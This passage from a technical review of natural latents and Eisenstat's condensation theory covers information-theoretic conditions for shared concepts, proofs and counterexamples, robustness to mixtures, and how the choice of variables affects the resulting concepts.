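For example, suppose we flip a coin 1,000 times, and Alice's concept is whether its bias is above one half. Any 999 flips leave about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about this, and adding up 1,000 such errors gives a bound of 41 bits. That bound is useless because the answer to this yes-or-no question has only one bit of entropy. Each half of the flips leaves more uncertainty, about 0.058 bits, but there are only two halves to add up, so the bound is 0.12 bits.

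The advantage of grouping depends on how we measure the errors. The March 2025 definition counts only the extra information that a missing part would have added. A single missing flip would have added almost nothing, and for the same coin the errors under this measure total about 0.02 bits for the separate flips and 0.03 bits for the halves. So grouping is essential if we measure how well the remaining data determine the concept, but it doesn't help here if we measure only how much worse the estimate becomes.

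### What Alice and Bob must already share

The theorem derives a shared concept from other things the agents have in common, but doesn't explain how they came to have those in common. It requires the agents to make the same predictions about the observables. Actual agents will agree only approximately, and the guarantee can fail even when their disagreements are small.

Alice and Bob also need to divide the data into X1 and X2 in the same way. Suppose Alice compares the first half of a series of flips with the second half, while Bob compares the odd-numbered flips with the even-numbered ones. Bob's latent could be a complete record of the odd-numbered flips, which mediates between his two observables. It doesn't mediate between Alice's, because the even-numbered flips in her first half still help to predict those in her second, so the theorem gives her no guarantee about his latent.

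Finally, Bob's latents must account for everything that connects the two observables. Wentworth and Lorell treat this as a normal aim when building a generative model, but a model can predict well without meeting it. Bob's model with the hidden switch is an example, since the switch alone doesn't mediate between the observables. We could meet the condition by counting the first flip as part of his latent, or the whole first batch when batches are longer. The guarantee would then hold, but only because anyone could calculate Alice's concept from the first batch.

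## When do natural latents exist, and how robust are they?

The translation theorem helps Alice only if she has a natural latent. Exact natural latents are extremely rare, so the theory depends on approximate ones and on how robust they are to small changes in the agents' predictions.

### Separate blocks

We can write the joint distribution of X1 and X2 as a table, with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. An exact natural latent exists only if we can sort the rows and columns into separate blocks that contain all the probability, with X1 and X2 independent within each block. The latent is then the label of the block.

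| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

In a table of the joint distribution of two observables, the row alone must determine the latent, and so must the column alone. If a cell's row gives one value and its column gives another, the cell must have probability zero. The other cells form one block for each value of the latent, and mediation requires the row and column to be independent within each block. Conversely, if a table has this form, either observable determines the block label, and the label mediates between them.

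If X1 and X2 are independent, the whole table is a single block, and the natural latent is a constant. If X2 is a copy of X1, each value has its own block, and the latent is X1 itself.

Now suppose we move 1% of the probability out of the two blocks and spread it evenly over the eight empty cells. Every row can then occur with every column, so the whole table is one block. X1 and X2 aren't independent within that block, so an exact natural latent no longer exists.

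Alice could still use the old block label, which records whether X1 is in the top two rows or the bottom two, so X1 determines it exactly. The label also mediates exactly, because the two rows in each half are identical, so knowing the row as well as the half gives no further information about X2. The only error is in recovering the label from X2, which indicates the wrong half 1% of the time and leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty. Therefore, if Bob's latent mediates perfectly, it leaves at most 0.081 bits of uncertainty about Alice's label.

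### Two older measures of common information

Information theorists studied both conditions separately in the 1970s. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner measured how much two variables have in common as the largest entropy of any variable that we can compute from either one alone. The documentation for dit, an information theory software package, explains this as a game in which two players each see one of the variables and, without communicating, must always write down the same symbol. They try to make that symbol's entropy as high as possible.

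With the original table, the players can write the block label and score 1 bit. After the 1% leak, any strategy that uses two different symbols will sometimes produce a mismatch, so the players can avoid mismatches only by writing the same symbol every time, which scores zero.

In 1975, Aaron Wyner started from mediation instead. His measure is the smallest amount of information about the pair that a mediating latent can contain. Ordinary mutual information always lies between the two measures.

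| Measure, in bits | Two clean blocks | After the 1% leak |
|---|---|---|
| Gács–Körner common information | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 1 | 0.919 |
| Wyner common information | 1 | 0.990 |

An exact natural latent exists if and only if the three measures are equal. If each observable determines the same label L, their mutual information is H(L) + I(X1;X2|L). It therefore equals H(L) only if I(X1;X2|L) is zero, which is the mediation condition.

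*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a forum post from June 2026, connects these measures to natural latents and points out that most distributions fail the test. Every pair of normally distributed variables whose correlation is neither zero nor perfect fails it, such as two noisy measurements of the same length. The sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", meaning that a randomly chosen distribution has essentially no chance of having one.

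The two measures don't settle the older question of how to divide information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) shows that redundancy measures based on these two can make some of the parts negative.

### Does a noisy latent imply a clean one?

Stochastic natural latents, which may contain irrelevant noise, have a looser redundancy condition than deterministic ones. The total errors are:

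- Deterministic: I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2)
- Stochastic: I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)

A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates the difference between the two kinds of latent with a bathroom, where the temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose that once you know the temperature, neither observation helps you predict the other, and that either observation alone gives you almost as much information about the temperature as both together. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, even though the observations don't determine it exactly. The corresponding deterministic latent is roughly whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. Another commenter noted that this works only if the mirror and your skin change at about the same temperature.

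Wentworth and Lorell conjecture that a stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one with comparable errors. This is true in the exact case, where the errors are zero. If neither observable adds any information about Λ once you know the other, a classical theorem implies that Λ contains no information about the observables beyond the block label, so we can drop the rest of Λ as noise.

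The approximate case is much harder, and on 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. One commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem* described two batches of 200 tosses of a coin labelled with its true bias. The commenter proposed the full label as a stochastic natural latent and its first binary digit, roughly whether the bias is above one half, as a deterministic one. But the digit fails the mediation condition, as the median did for Carol's coin. If all biases are equally likely, the batches still share about 1.8 bits of information once we know the digit.

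### The proof of August 2025

On 22 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof, with errors at most about nine times as large. It had three steps:

1. Replace the latent with a resampled one. We look only at X2, work out the probability of each value of Λ, and draw a new value Λ′ at random with those probabilities. X1 then provides no extra information about Λ′ once we know X2, so one redundancy condition holds exactly.
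2. Among the latents that satisfy this condition exactly, improve Λ′ until no error can fall without another rising. Calculus then shows that if two values of the latent can both occur with the same value of X2, they imply the same distribution for X1.
3. Merge all such values. This doesn't increase any of the errors, and X2 now determines the merged latent completely.

In the bathroom example, the procedure would probably merge all the temperatures at which the mirror fogs into one value and all other temperatures into another. The proof shows that a suitable latent exists but doesn't give a direct way to construct it.

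Step 1 needs the resampled latent to have only slightly larger errors than the original. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved this in an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They argued that if each redundancy error of Λ is at most ε, then the remaining redundancy error of Λ′ is at most 9ε.

They first shrank the errors by replacing Λ with a variable that equals Λ with some small probability and is otherwise blank. This reduces all the errors by the same factor, so it seemed enough to prove the bound for tiny errors. When two distributions are very close, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them behaves like a squared distance in ordinary geometry. They could then go from one distribution to another in three steps, each of length at most √ε. The total distance is at most 3√ε, and squaring it gives 9ε.

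Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake while working through the proof. The geometric approximation requires the *ratio* of the two distributions' probabilities to be close to 1. Suppose one distribution gives some value a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.4. Shrinking both by a factor of a thousand gives 0.0002 and 0.0004. The difference is now tiny, but the second probability is still twice the first, so the approximation is no better than before.

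They also had a counterexample in which the error of the resampled latent was more than ten times the larger of the two original errors. Both pairs of researchers had already seen such cases in their numerical tests and blamed rounding errors. Later examples showed that the ratio can be arbitrarily large, so the resampling theorem fails for every constant factor. Wentworth and Lorell then estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

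### Attempts at a repair

The conjecture itself could still be true. Gillen and Harwood searched for counterexamples and found none. The error of the best deterministic latent they found was always within a factor of two of the best stochastic latent's error.

Wentworth and Lorell proved a weaker statement about resampling in the same thread. Suppose we sample X1 given X2, then sample the latent given that X1. The resulting joint distribution differs from the original by at most the sum of the two redundancy errors. This doesn't bound the redundancy error of the resampled latent, and the broken proof required such a bound.

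Another approach was to change the measure of error. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* proves a version of the theorem using a divergence whose square root is a true distance, so the distances between successive stages can be added to bound the total. But a small Jensen–Shannon error can still be very large when measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as before, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds one bit and the Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit.

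*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* shows that if a latent is a function of the two observables, its deterministic redundancy errors are at most H(X2|X1) and H(X1|X2). This is because if we know X1, our only uncertainty about the latent comes from our uncertainty about X2, and vice versa. The bounds are useful when each observable nearly determines the other, but not for the leaky table, where they allow errors of up to 1.081 bits and the block label's actual errors are only 0 and 0.081 bits. Gillen and Harwood also wrote a post on the case where each observable has only two values.

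### The new proof

On 11 August 2026, David Lorell posted *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, which contains a valid proof. There is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)]

Lorell's proof gives C = 1771 for any finite number of possible values. The 2025 attempt had also assumed that every combination of values was possible, and the new theorem drops this assumption.

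Lorell spent about a month getting large language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. He didn't write a prose version and said he hadn't studied the proof closely, so nobody has given a simple explanation of why the theorem is true. A commenter posted a review of an improved version, written by the AI model Claude Opus 5. According to the review, one of the main tools is maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2.

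A computer check guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, which might not be the intended one. One commenter, who had written the conjecture in Lean by hand before Lorell's post, connected the new proof to that version.

Readers, also using language models, then reduced the constant from 1771 to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7. Lorell had expected a true value of about 1.838 based on numerical tests, but a computer calculation has since shown that it is greater than 2. A factor of 2 is enough when the observables are binary. Another commenter extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

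The size of the constant C matters because Γ could be trivial. A Γ that always has the same value has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information I(X1;X2). The theorem therefore guarantees an informative latent only if C times the stochastic error is less than I(X1;X2).

For Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, the coin's exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, with half a bit from each redundancy condition and none from mediation. The batches share only 3.9 bits, so even with C = 7 the theorem doesn't rule out a constant Γ. The latent with ten ranges is a better choice, with a total error of about 1.6 bits. With a million flips in each batch, the shared information rises to 8.9 bits while the stochastic error stays at about 1 bit. The theorem then rules out a constant Γ if C = 7, but still not if C = 1771.

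The theorem also limits only the total error. One commenter wanted a version that finds a deterministic latent with no more mediation error than the stochastic one and a comparable redundancy error. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X1 be a fair coin flip and let X2 be a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic latent has a 1% chance of showing X1 and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits and its redundancy error is 0.005 bits. A constant latent's mediation error is slightly too high, at 0.531 bits, which is all the information that X1 and X2 share. Any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, about 100 times that of the stochastic latent. The counterexample works because randomness lets a latent include a small part of a concept instead of all or none of it.

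In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell expected the theorem to be foundational for nearly all their later work, partly for a practical reason: stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to look for in data. We can search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, and the theorem then implies that a deterministic latent also exists. But their September 2025 paper doesn't depend on the theorem, and one person who worked on improving the bound doubts that the theorem is especially important to the wider research programme.

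### The largest redundant variable

If no natural latent exists, Alice could still look for the largest concept she can recover from either observable alone. In the exact case, this is the Gács–Körner block label, which always exists for finite tables but may be a constant. On 6 May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a second bounty ($500 + $500) for settling whether an approximate version always exists. They call it a maximal redund, meaning a redundant variable that determines all other redundant variables.

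Carol's coin illustrates the difficulty. Either batch of 1,000 flips nearly always reveals whether the bias is above 0.50, and the same is true for 0.51, 0.52 and so on. The answer to each question is a nearly redundant variable. But a variable that combined all the answers would specify which of 100 ranges contains the bias, and each batch leaves about 2.3 bits of uncertainty about that. Anyone defining "approximately maximal" has to decide how many such small errors to allow.

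The August 2026 theorem doesn't answer the question, because it assumes a latent that mediates at least approximately. After the new proof, a reader asked Lorell whether there had been progress on redunds, and nobody in the discussion reported a solution.

### Tiny mixtures

The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions. Near agreement doesn't guarantee that their natural latents will nearly match, as a counterexample in Wentworth's June 2024 post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows.

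Suppose X1 is a million random bits that enter a communication channel, and X2 is the million bits that come out. If the channel works, X2 is a copy of X1. If it is broken, X2 is random and unrelated to X1. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ that the channel is broken, and Bob gives the same probability that it works.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million bits in each message. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, X1. It mediates exactly, and because she thinks X2 will almost certainly match X1, its redundancy error is about a billionth of a bit. Bob's natural latent is empty. It is perfectly redundant, and because he thinks X1 and X2 are almost certainly unrelated, its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents therefore have tiny errors, yet they differ by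 a million bits. Longer messages and smaller probabilities can make the errors as small as we like and the difference as large as we like, even relative to the divergence.

A fair objection is that Alice and Bob don't even approximately agree. Fifty bits is the evidence we would get from 50 heads in a row when deciding whether a coin is fair or has two heads. Alice expects the output to match the input and Bob doesn't, so looking at both messages once would settle which of them is right. In the post, Wentworth and Lorell accept that the two distributions are intuitively very different and consider using another measure. But they want to connect natural latents to thermodynamics, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence suits that purpose.

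A stricter measure of disagreement wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose Bob is now certain that the channel is broken, while Alice gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. Bob's natural latent is still empty, but Alice's has to include the message whenever it gets through, about 1,000 bits on average. This is possible because the observables are large. The 1% leak in the four-by-four table caused an error of only 0.081 bits because the block label was a single bit. If the label had been a million bits long, the same leak would have caused an error of about 10,000 bits.

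Several commenters doubted that natural latents *should* survive such changes. One gave the example of two rival theories of brain activity, where a short paper reporting a decisive experiment might contain very little information but completely change the concepts researchers use. Another compared the jump to a phase change but hoped such points would be rare. A third worried about the consequences for alignment, because if two agents can share the observables and have similar models but still form different concepts, then pointing to the observables doesn't specify which concept we mean.

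### How much does the theorem on mixtures repair?

One possible remedy is to choose the latent in a standard way. Alice could redraw each observable given the other and use the redrawn pair as her latent, and Bob could do the same with his own model. In the channel example, the information these latents contain still differs by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about X1 and X2. In July 2024, Wentworth gave a general bound on this kind of disagreement. He called the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of variables.

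*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (August 2024) proves a theorem about weighted mixtures of several distributions over the same variables. If a latent is approximately natural over the mixture, and remains so when the weights change, then it is approximately natural over each of the original distributions. The theorem was meant to explain how redness could be one concept that applies to both a marker and a car.

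To apply this to the channel, let the latent be the whole message if X1 and X2 match (the channel works) and a blank if they don't (the channel is broken). This latent mediates almost exactly, whatever probability we give to the channel working. Someone who sees only one observable might not know whether the message got through, but that is a yes-or-no question, so each redundancy error is at most one bit out of a million.

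Alice and Bob could therefore both use this latent. It nearly always equals X1 in Alice's model and nearly always equals the empty latent in Bob's, so each would see it as almost the same as the latent they already had. A commenter on the original post suggested that realistic agents would do something similar, keeping a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis instead of one set for the mixture.

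However, the theorem assumes that a robust latent exists and doesn't show when one does. It also requires the latent to work for all the weights, while Alice and Bob each check only their own model. Bob has little reason to keep a variable he expects to always be blank, and an agent who has never thought of a working channel couldn't include one in the mixture. In a discussion of their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged they still had no general guarantee for agents whose predictions agree only approximately.

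## Can a whole ontology be defined, and not just one concept?

A natural latent is a single variable that captures what some observables have in common, but an ontology contains many overlapping concepts. For example, "animal" covers cats and dogs, "dog" covers only dogs, and the colour of one dog's coat concerns only that dog. Wentworth and Lorell can, to some extent, get several concepts out of natural latents. According to *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly update on their research, they take a summary of a whole system and look for components that are natural over different physical chunks of it, which can divide an electronic circuit into wires and transistors. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) instead defines what makes a good arrangement of all the latents at once.

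### One latent for each set of observables

Eisenstat allows one latent for every non-empty set of observables, which we can call the latent's scope. With three observables there are seven possible scopes, and Λ₁₂ is the latent that helps explain X₁ and X₂ but not X₃. With 36 observables there are nearly 69 billion scopes, but most of their latents will be constants that we can ignore. One latent is above another if its scope strictly contains the other's. The only rule is that each observable must be a function of the latents whose scopes include it.

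Many arrangements obey this rule, so Eisenstat scores them. In the review *Condensation*, Abram Demski (2025) explains the score with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the clerk answers from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The score is the total amount of text fetched, and lower is better. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained them separately, the clerk would fetch the same explanation twice for a visitor who asked about both subjects. Moving the explanation to a third notebook with both tags reduces the text fetched.

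In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents, the tags are scopes and the questions are observables. The conditioned score of a set of observables B is

S(B) = Σ H(Λ_A | all latents above Λ_A)

where the sum runs over every scope A that shares at least one observable with B. The entropy is conditional because the clerk always fetches the notebooks above a notebook along with it, so the lower one needn't repeat what they contain.

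The score is always at least H(X_B), the joint entropy of the observables in B. If the latents in the sum are listed from largest scope to smallest, their joint entropy is the sum of each one's entropy given all those earlier in the list. The score conditions each latent only on the latents above it, which are some of those earlier ones, so the score is at least the latents' joint entropy. That joint entropy is at least H(X_B), because the latents determine X_B. If the score equals H(X_B) for every possible B, Eisenstat calls the arrangement a perfect condensation.

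### Three words on one topic

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from the two words for that topic, "cat" and "dog" for animals or "hammer" and "saw" for tools. Each word has 2 bits of entropy, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. Two words together have 3 bits and all three have 4, because the bit for their shared topic counts only once.

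The best arrangement puts the topic in Λ₁₂₃ and each word's private bit in its own latent. To answer a question about words 1 and 2, we read the topic and two private bits, which makes 3 bits, the minimum. The alternatives waste something on at least one question:

| Arrangement | One word | Two words | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible score | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic in Λ₁₂₃, private bits separate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
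| Each word stored whole, nothing shared | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in Λ₁₂₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic in Λ₂₃, word 1 stored whole | 2 | 3 for words 2 and 3, otherwise 4 | 5 |

The last arrangement puts the topic in the wrong place, so word 1 has to contain its own copy. Any question about word 1 and another word then has to include both copies.

Storing everything in one latent is ordinary compression, which is ideal for reproducing the whole data set but poor for answering a question about one word. Condensation adds the ability to answer typical questions from small parts of the stored information, which *Condensation and Relevance* calls "local relevance".

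### Four clusters in two groups

A larger example has 36 points on a plane. They form four clusters, arranged in two pairs, and the clusters in each pair lie fairly close together. All four clusters have the same shape, which may be round or stretched along either diagonal. The positions and the shape vary between data sets.

An autoregressive model predicts each point from all the points before it, as a language model predicts the next word. It can match the distribution of the data perfectly, but the latent for the first point has all 36 points in its scope, the latent for the second has 35, and so on. A question about the first point needs only one latent, and its score is perfect. A question about the last point needs all 36, so its score counts the entropy of the entire data set, even though the answer is the location of one point. Most other questions also score badly.

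Image generators often feed one long random vector through a neural network instead. A model of the 36 points built this way would have to read the whole vector to answer any question, so it would do well only on questions about every point at once.

A hierarchical model has one latent for the shape of the clusters (which concerns all 36 points), one for each group's centre, one for each cluster's centre, and one for each point's random scatter. To answer a question about one point, we read its scatter, its cluster's centre, its group's centre and the shape. Reading only these latents comes much closer to the minimum. The remaining excess is exactly our uncertainty about them after seeing the point. From one point we can locate its cluster fairly well but learn little about whether the clusters are round or stretched. Our uncertainty about the shape can add as much as 1.6 bits to the excess,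 the maximum entropy of a choice among three shapes.

All three models could make the same predictions, but the conditioned score gives a reason to prefer the third.

### When is perfect condensation possible?

Theorem 5.10 in Eisenstat's paper gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient. First, each observable in a latent's scope must determine that latent by itself, so in the example any one word must reveal the topic. Second, the latents must form a Bayes net in which each latent's parents are the latents above it, so the three private bits must be independent given the topic.

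The bag of coins fails the first condition, since a flip doesn't identify the coin with certainty. If the coin's identity is in Λ₁₂, the score for a single flip is 1.469 bits and the minimum is 1 bit. The extra 0.469 bits are Alice's remaining uncertainty about which coin it was.

Some distributions rule out even a nearly perfect condensation. Demski attributes this to negative interaction information, which the exclusive-or example illustrates. Any two of its three observables together have 2 bits of entropy, and so do all three. Adding the third observable to a question about the other two must therefore not raise the score, so there can be no private latents. To give each observable a score of 1 bit and all three a score of 2, we would have to put 1 bit in each of Λ₁₂, Λ₁₃ and Λ₂₃, and −1 bit in Λ₁₂₃. Entropy can't be negative, so every arrangement exceeds the minimum by at least a quarter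 of a bit on some question.

### What two perfect condensations share

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. By Theorem 5.15, for any scope, Alice's latent with that scope and all the latents above it together determine Bob's corresponding collection, and vice versa.

The reason is a repeated use of the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Take Alice's topic latent:

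1. Word 1 determines Alice's topic, and Bob's latents for word 1 determine word 1. So those latents determine her topic.
2. In the same way, Bob's latents for word 2 determine her topic.
3. These two collections of Bob's latents are independent given the latents that belong to both. The latents in both collections therefore mediate, and Alice's topic is redundant, so they determine it.
4. Repeating the step with word 3 removes every latent of Bob's except Λ₁₂₃.

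For lower-level latents, the agreement doesn't hold one latent at a time. Suppose Alice's private bit for word 1 groups "cat" with "hammer" and "dog" with "saw", while Bob's groups "cat" with "saw" and "dog" with "hammer". Both arrangements are perfect. Alice's bit can be converted into Bob's if the topic is known. Without the topic, it gives no information about Bob's, because "cat" and "hammer" have the same value for her and opposite values for him.

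So the theorem guarantees that Alice can translate her private bit together with the topic, but not the private bit alone. The guarantee is trivial for a latent that concerns only one observable, because that latent and everything above it amount to the observable itself, which Alice and Bob already share. The theorem is most informative for latents that cover many observables and have few other latents above them.

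### Imperfect condensations

Eisenstat's Theorem 6.8 covers the approximate case by adding up two kinds of error in this argument: the uncertainty about Alice's latent given some of the observables, and the dependence that remains between collections of Bob's latents given the ones they share. If both agents' scores are within ε bits of the minimum for every question, Bob's Λ₁₂₃ leaves at most 5ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's topic. Of this, 3ε comes from recovering the topic from each word and 2ε from combining the three collections.

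Each combining step removes some of Bob's latents from the collection that determines Alice's, so the total error depends on how many latents Bob has and how many we remove. The theorem lets us choose which ones to keep. When a little information has leaked into neighbouring concepts, keeping those neighbours makes the error smaller but the match less exact.

Even so, the score can be low for every question only if single observations reveal a great deal. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) therefore proposes a looser property, almost perfect condensation. It limits the number of latents. Each latent must be nearly recoverable from any sufficiently large number of the observables in its scope, and the latents must be nearly independent given the shared latents above them. In his example, there are many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is, say, the sum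 of one roll from each of two dice. A single sum reveals little about either die's bias, so the conditioned score for that sum is bad. But if a die contributes to many sums, together they provide enough evidence to estimate its bias.

Eisenstat also describes a condition he calls well-separatedness: roughly, that the scopes of any two latents differ by many observables. If both agents' latents are well separated, they should match one to one, though translating between the members of a pair may still require the latents above them, as with Alice's and Bob's private bits. Without well-separatedness, each of Alice's latents is still nearly determined by a small set of Bob's. Eisenstat says theorems like these can be proved, but he states the results informally and considers several choices in the definition somewhat arbitrary.

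A random walk shows why a one-to-one match between two models' latents can be too strict a requirement. Suppose a walker starts at midnight and takes one step left or right every minute. Alice's latents record the walker's position at noon, then at times that divide each half of the day, and so on for smaller intervals. Bob's latents do the same with different times. Both models satisfy the independence conditions exactly, because the walk's past and future are independent given its position at any moment, yet none of Alice's latents exactly matches one of Bob's. But a few of Bob's latents together can approximate one of Alice's. If his include the positions at 11:50 and 12:10, for example, he can estimate the noon position to within about two steps, while an estimate from the starting point alone would typically be off by about 27.

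Ordinary scenes may be harder still. Eisenstat considers a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's approximate position and others for the details of its branches. If the tree is much larger than a given branch, we can estimate the tree's position without looking at that branch, and the two latents are well separated. But we may need to look at a large branch to know the tree's rough shape. The definition then requires the scopes to be far apart for one purpose and close together for another. He suggests test cases from statistical physics, where structures exist at every scale, but has no general treatment of them.

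### From natural latents to condensations and back

A natural latent gives a simple condensation. Put Λ at the top, let the latent for each single observable be the observable itself, and leave the others empty. For any set B, the excess of the conditioned score over its minimum is then

[Σ H(Xᵢ|Λ) − H(X_B|Λ)] + H(Λ|X_B)

where the sum runs over the observables in B. The part in brackets is the mediation error over B, and the rest is the uncertainty about Λ given those observables. If the mediation error and each redundancy error are at most ε, the excess is at most 2ε for every question.

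Conversely, a condensation provides a latent for any group of two or more observables, formed by combining all the latents whose scopes include at least two members of the group. If the condensation's scores are within ε of the minimum, this combined latent mediates between the members with an error of at most ε, and the members determine it to within ε bits even if any one of them is left out. It is therefore an approximate natural latent in the weak sense. A single member may not determine it, because some of the latents it combines might concern only two of the other members.

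To get the strong version, we keep only the latents whose scopes include the entire group. Each member then determines the combined latent to within ε bits. But this discards whatever is shared only within smaller subgroups. If the latents we dropped have δ bits of entropy given the ones we kept, the mediation error for a group of n observables is at most ε + nδ. So the strong version works when the group has almost no finer structure. For two points in the same cluster, the cluster's centre, its group's centre and the shape together form an approximately natural latent, to the extent that one point determines them. For all 36 points, the shape alone is a poor natural latent, since it doesn't explain why the points gather in four places.

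The agreement theorem for exact natural latents is a special case of Theorem 5.15. If Alice's natural latent is at the top of one condensation and Bob's is at the top of another, nothing is above either of them, so each determines the other. Unlike Wentworth's theory, condensation also has latents for individual observables, which store the details that remain after we remove everything shared.

### Demski's reservations

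Demski finds the theory exciting but writes that condensation "isn't a very good model of cognition", because it counts the effort of retrieving information but not of computing with it. The clerks can follow any instructions in the notebooks, however long that takes, whereas a real mind might prefer a longer notebook that is quicker to use.

Demski also thinks the rules of the information desk seem artificial. The results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on the clerk fetching every notebook with a matching tag. We could just as well treat "the capital of France and the capital of Germany" as one complicated question, and let the clerk use a general notebook to look up which others to fetch. The most efficient plan would then be to write a separate answer for every possible combination of questions. No notebook would be shared, so we could learn nothing about concepts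 from the theory.

That plan would take a lot of storage, since separate answers to all seven combinations of the three words would occupy 19 bits instead of 4. Demski suggests counting both storage and retrieval. If only storage mattered, we would compress everything together, and if only retrieval mattered, we would write every answer separately, so shared concepts might emerge somewhere in between. Nobody has yet developed this into a theory.

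Another reservation is that entropy can understate the length of a notebook. Compression can get very close to Shannon's minimum by encoding many things together. A thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time take about 469 bits. But a notebook about one flip needs a whole bit, however biased the coin is. We could put the thousand flips in one notebook, but the clerk would then have to fetch all of it to answer a question about one flip. The score is therefore a bound that real notebooks may not reach.

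The theory also doesn't include a method for finding a good condensation. Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting features from small language models, but hasn't tested the central prediction that two arrangements with good scores will contain the same concepts.

### Representations, laws and details

An agent with the right latents would still lack much of what people normally mean by understanding the world. *The Plan* lists several things that natural latents don't provide, and condensation doesn't provide them either.

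One is how to represent the information. The conditions for a natural latent determine what information it must contain, but any relabelling of its values also satisfies them. The same is true of condensation, where Alice and Bob could choose different private bits and both get a perfect score. Wentworth wants to know which representations are natural. He observes that nearly all technical diagrams, from circuits to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines (he calls them string diagrams), and asks whether this format is fully general for high-level descriptions.

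A commenter offers another explanation, that people can't keep track of many interacting causes and so only draw diagrams of things with few causes. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because it would need a vast number of arrows. If the commenter is right, the diagrams may be better evidence of the limits of human memory than of natural abstractions.

The theory also barely covers laws. Natural latents might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the variables to use for a gas, but they don't give the equation that relates them. Wentworth and Lorell have no general account of what such laws look like or how to derive them efficiently from a system's small-scale behaviour.

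Finally, Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to go efficiently from a summary back to the details. Suppose we know the large-scale state of some material and want to generate a realistic arrangement of the atoms in one small region. Those atoms depend on the ones just outside the region, so we first need a realistic sample of that boundary. But the summary omits the boundary too, and they don't know how to sample it.

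## Do the definitions depend on who is looking?

Information at a distance, redundancy, natural latents and condensation all start from a list of variables. Someone has to choose that list, and a different list can give different concepts for the same physical system.

### Two particles on a line

Suppose two particles sit on a line with a mark at zero. They are always on the same side of the mark, left or right with equal probability, and each is equally likely to be anywhere on that side within one unit of the mark. We can tell the side from either position, and once we know the side, neither position helps to predict the other. The side is therefore an exact natural latent, with an entropy of one bit.

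Physicists often describe a pair of particles by their midpoint and separation (the first position minus the second) instead. This loses no information, since we can calculate the two positions from these numbers. We can still tell the side from the midpoint, but the separation gives no information about the side because it has the same distribution on the left as on the right. The midpoint and separation share 0.44 bits of information, because particles nearly one unit apart must have a midpoint about half a unit from the mark. Only a constant satisfies the redundancy condition, and conditioning on a constant doesn't remove those 0.44 bits, so the pair has no exact natural latent in this description.

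Suppose Alice describes the two particles by their positions, and Bob describes them by their midpoint and separation. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the particles. Bob could use the separation as his latent, since it trivially mediates between his two observables, but it gives no information about Alice's latent.

The detailed 2023 review of Wentworth's work raised this problem with a similar pair of particles. It also arises with two normally distributed variables that have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. They share about 1.2 bits of information, while their sum and difference are independent and share none. Switching from one pair to the other can therefore remove or create shared information.

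Alice can convert one particle's position from metres to feet, or relabel its values in any other reversible way, without affecting either condition. A change of variables can affect the conditions only when a new variable combines several old ones.

### Does locality pick out the right variables?

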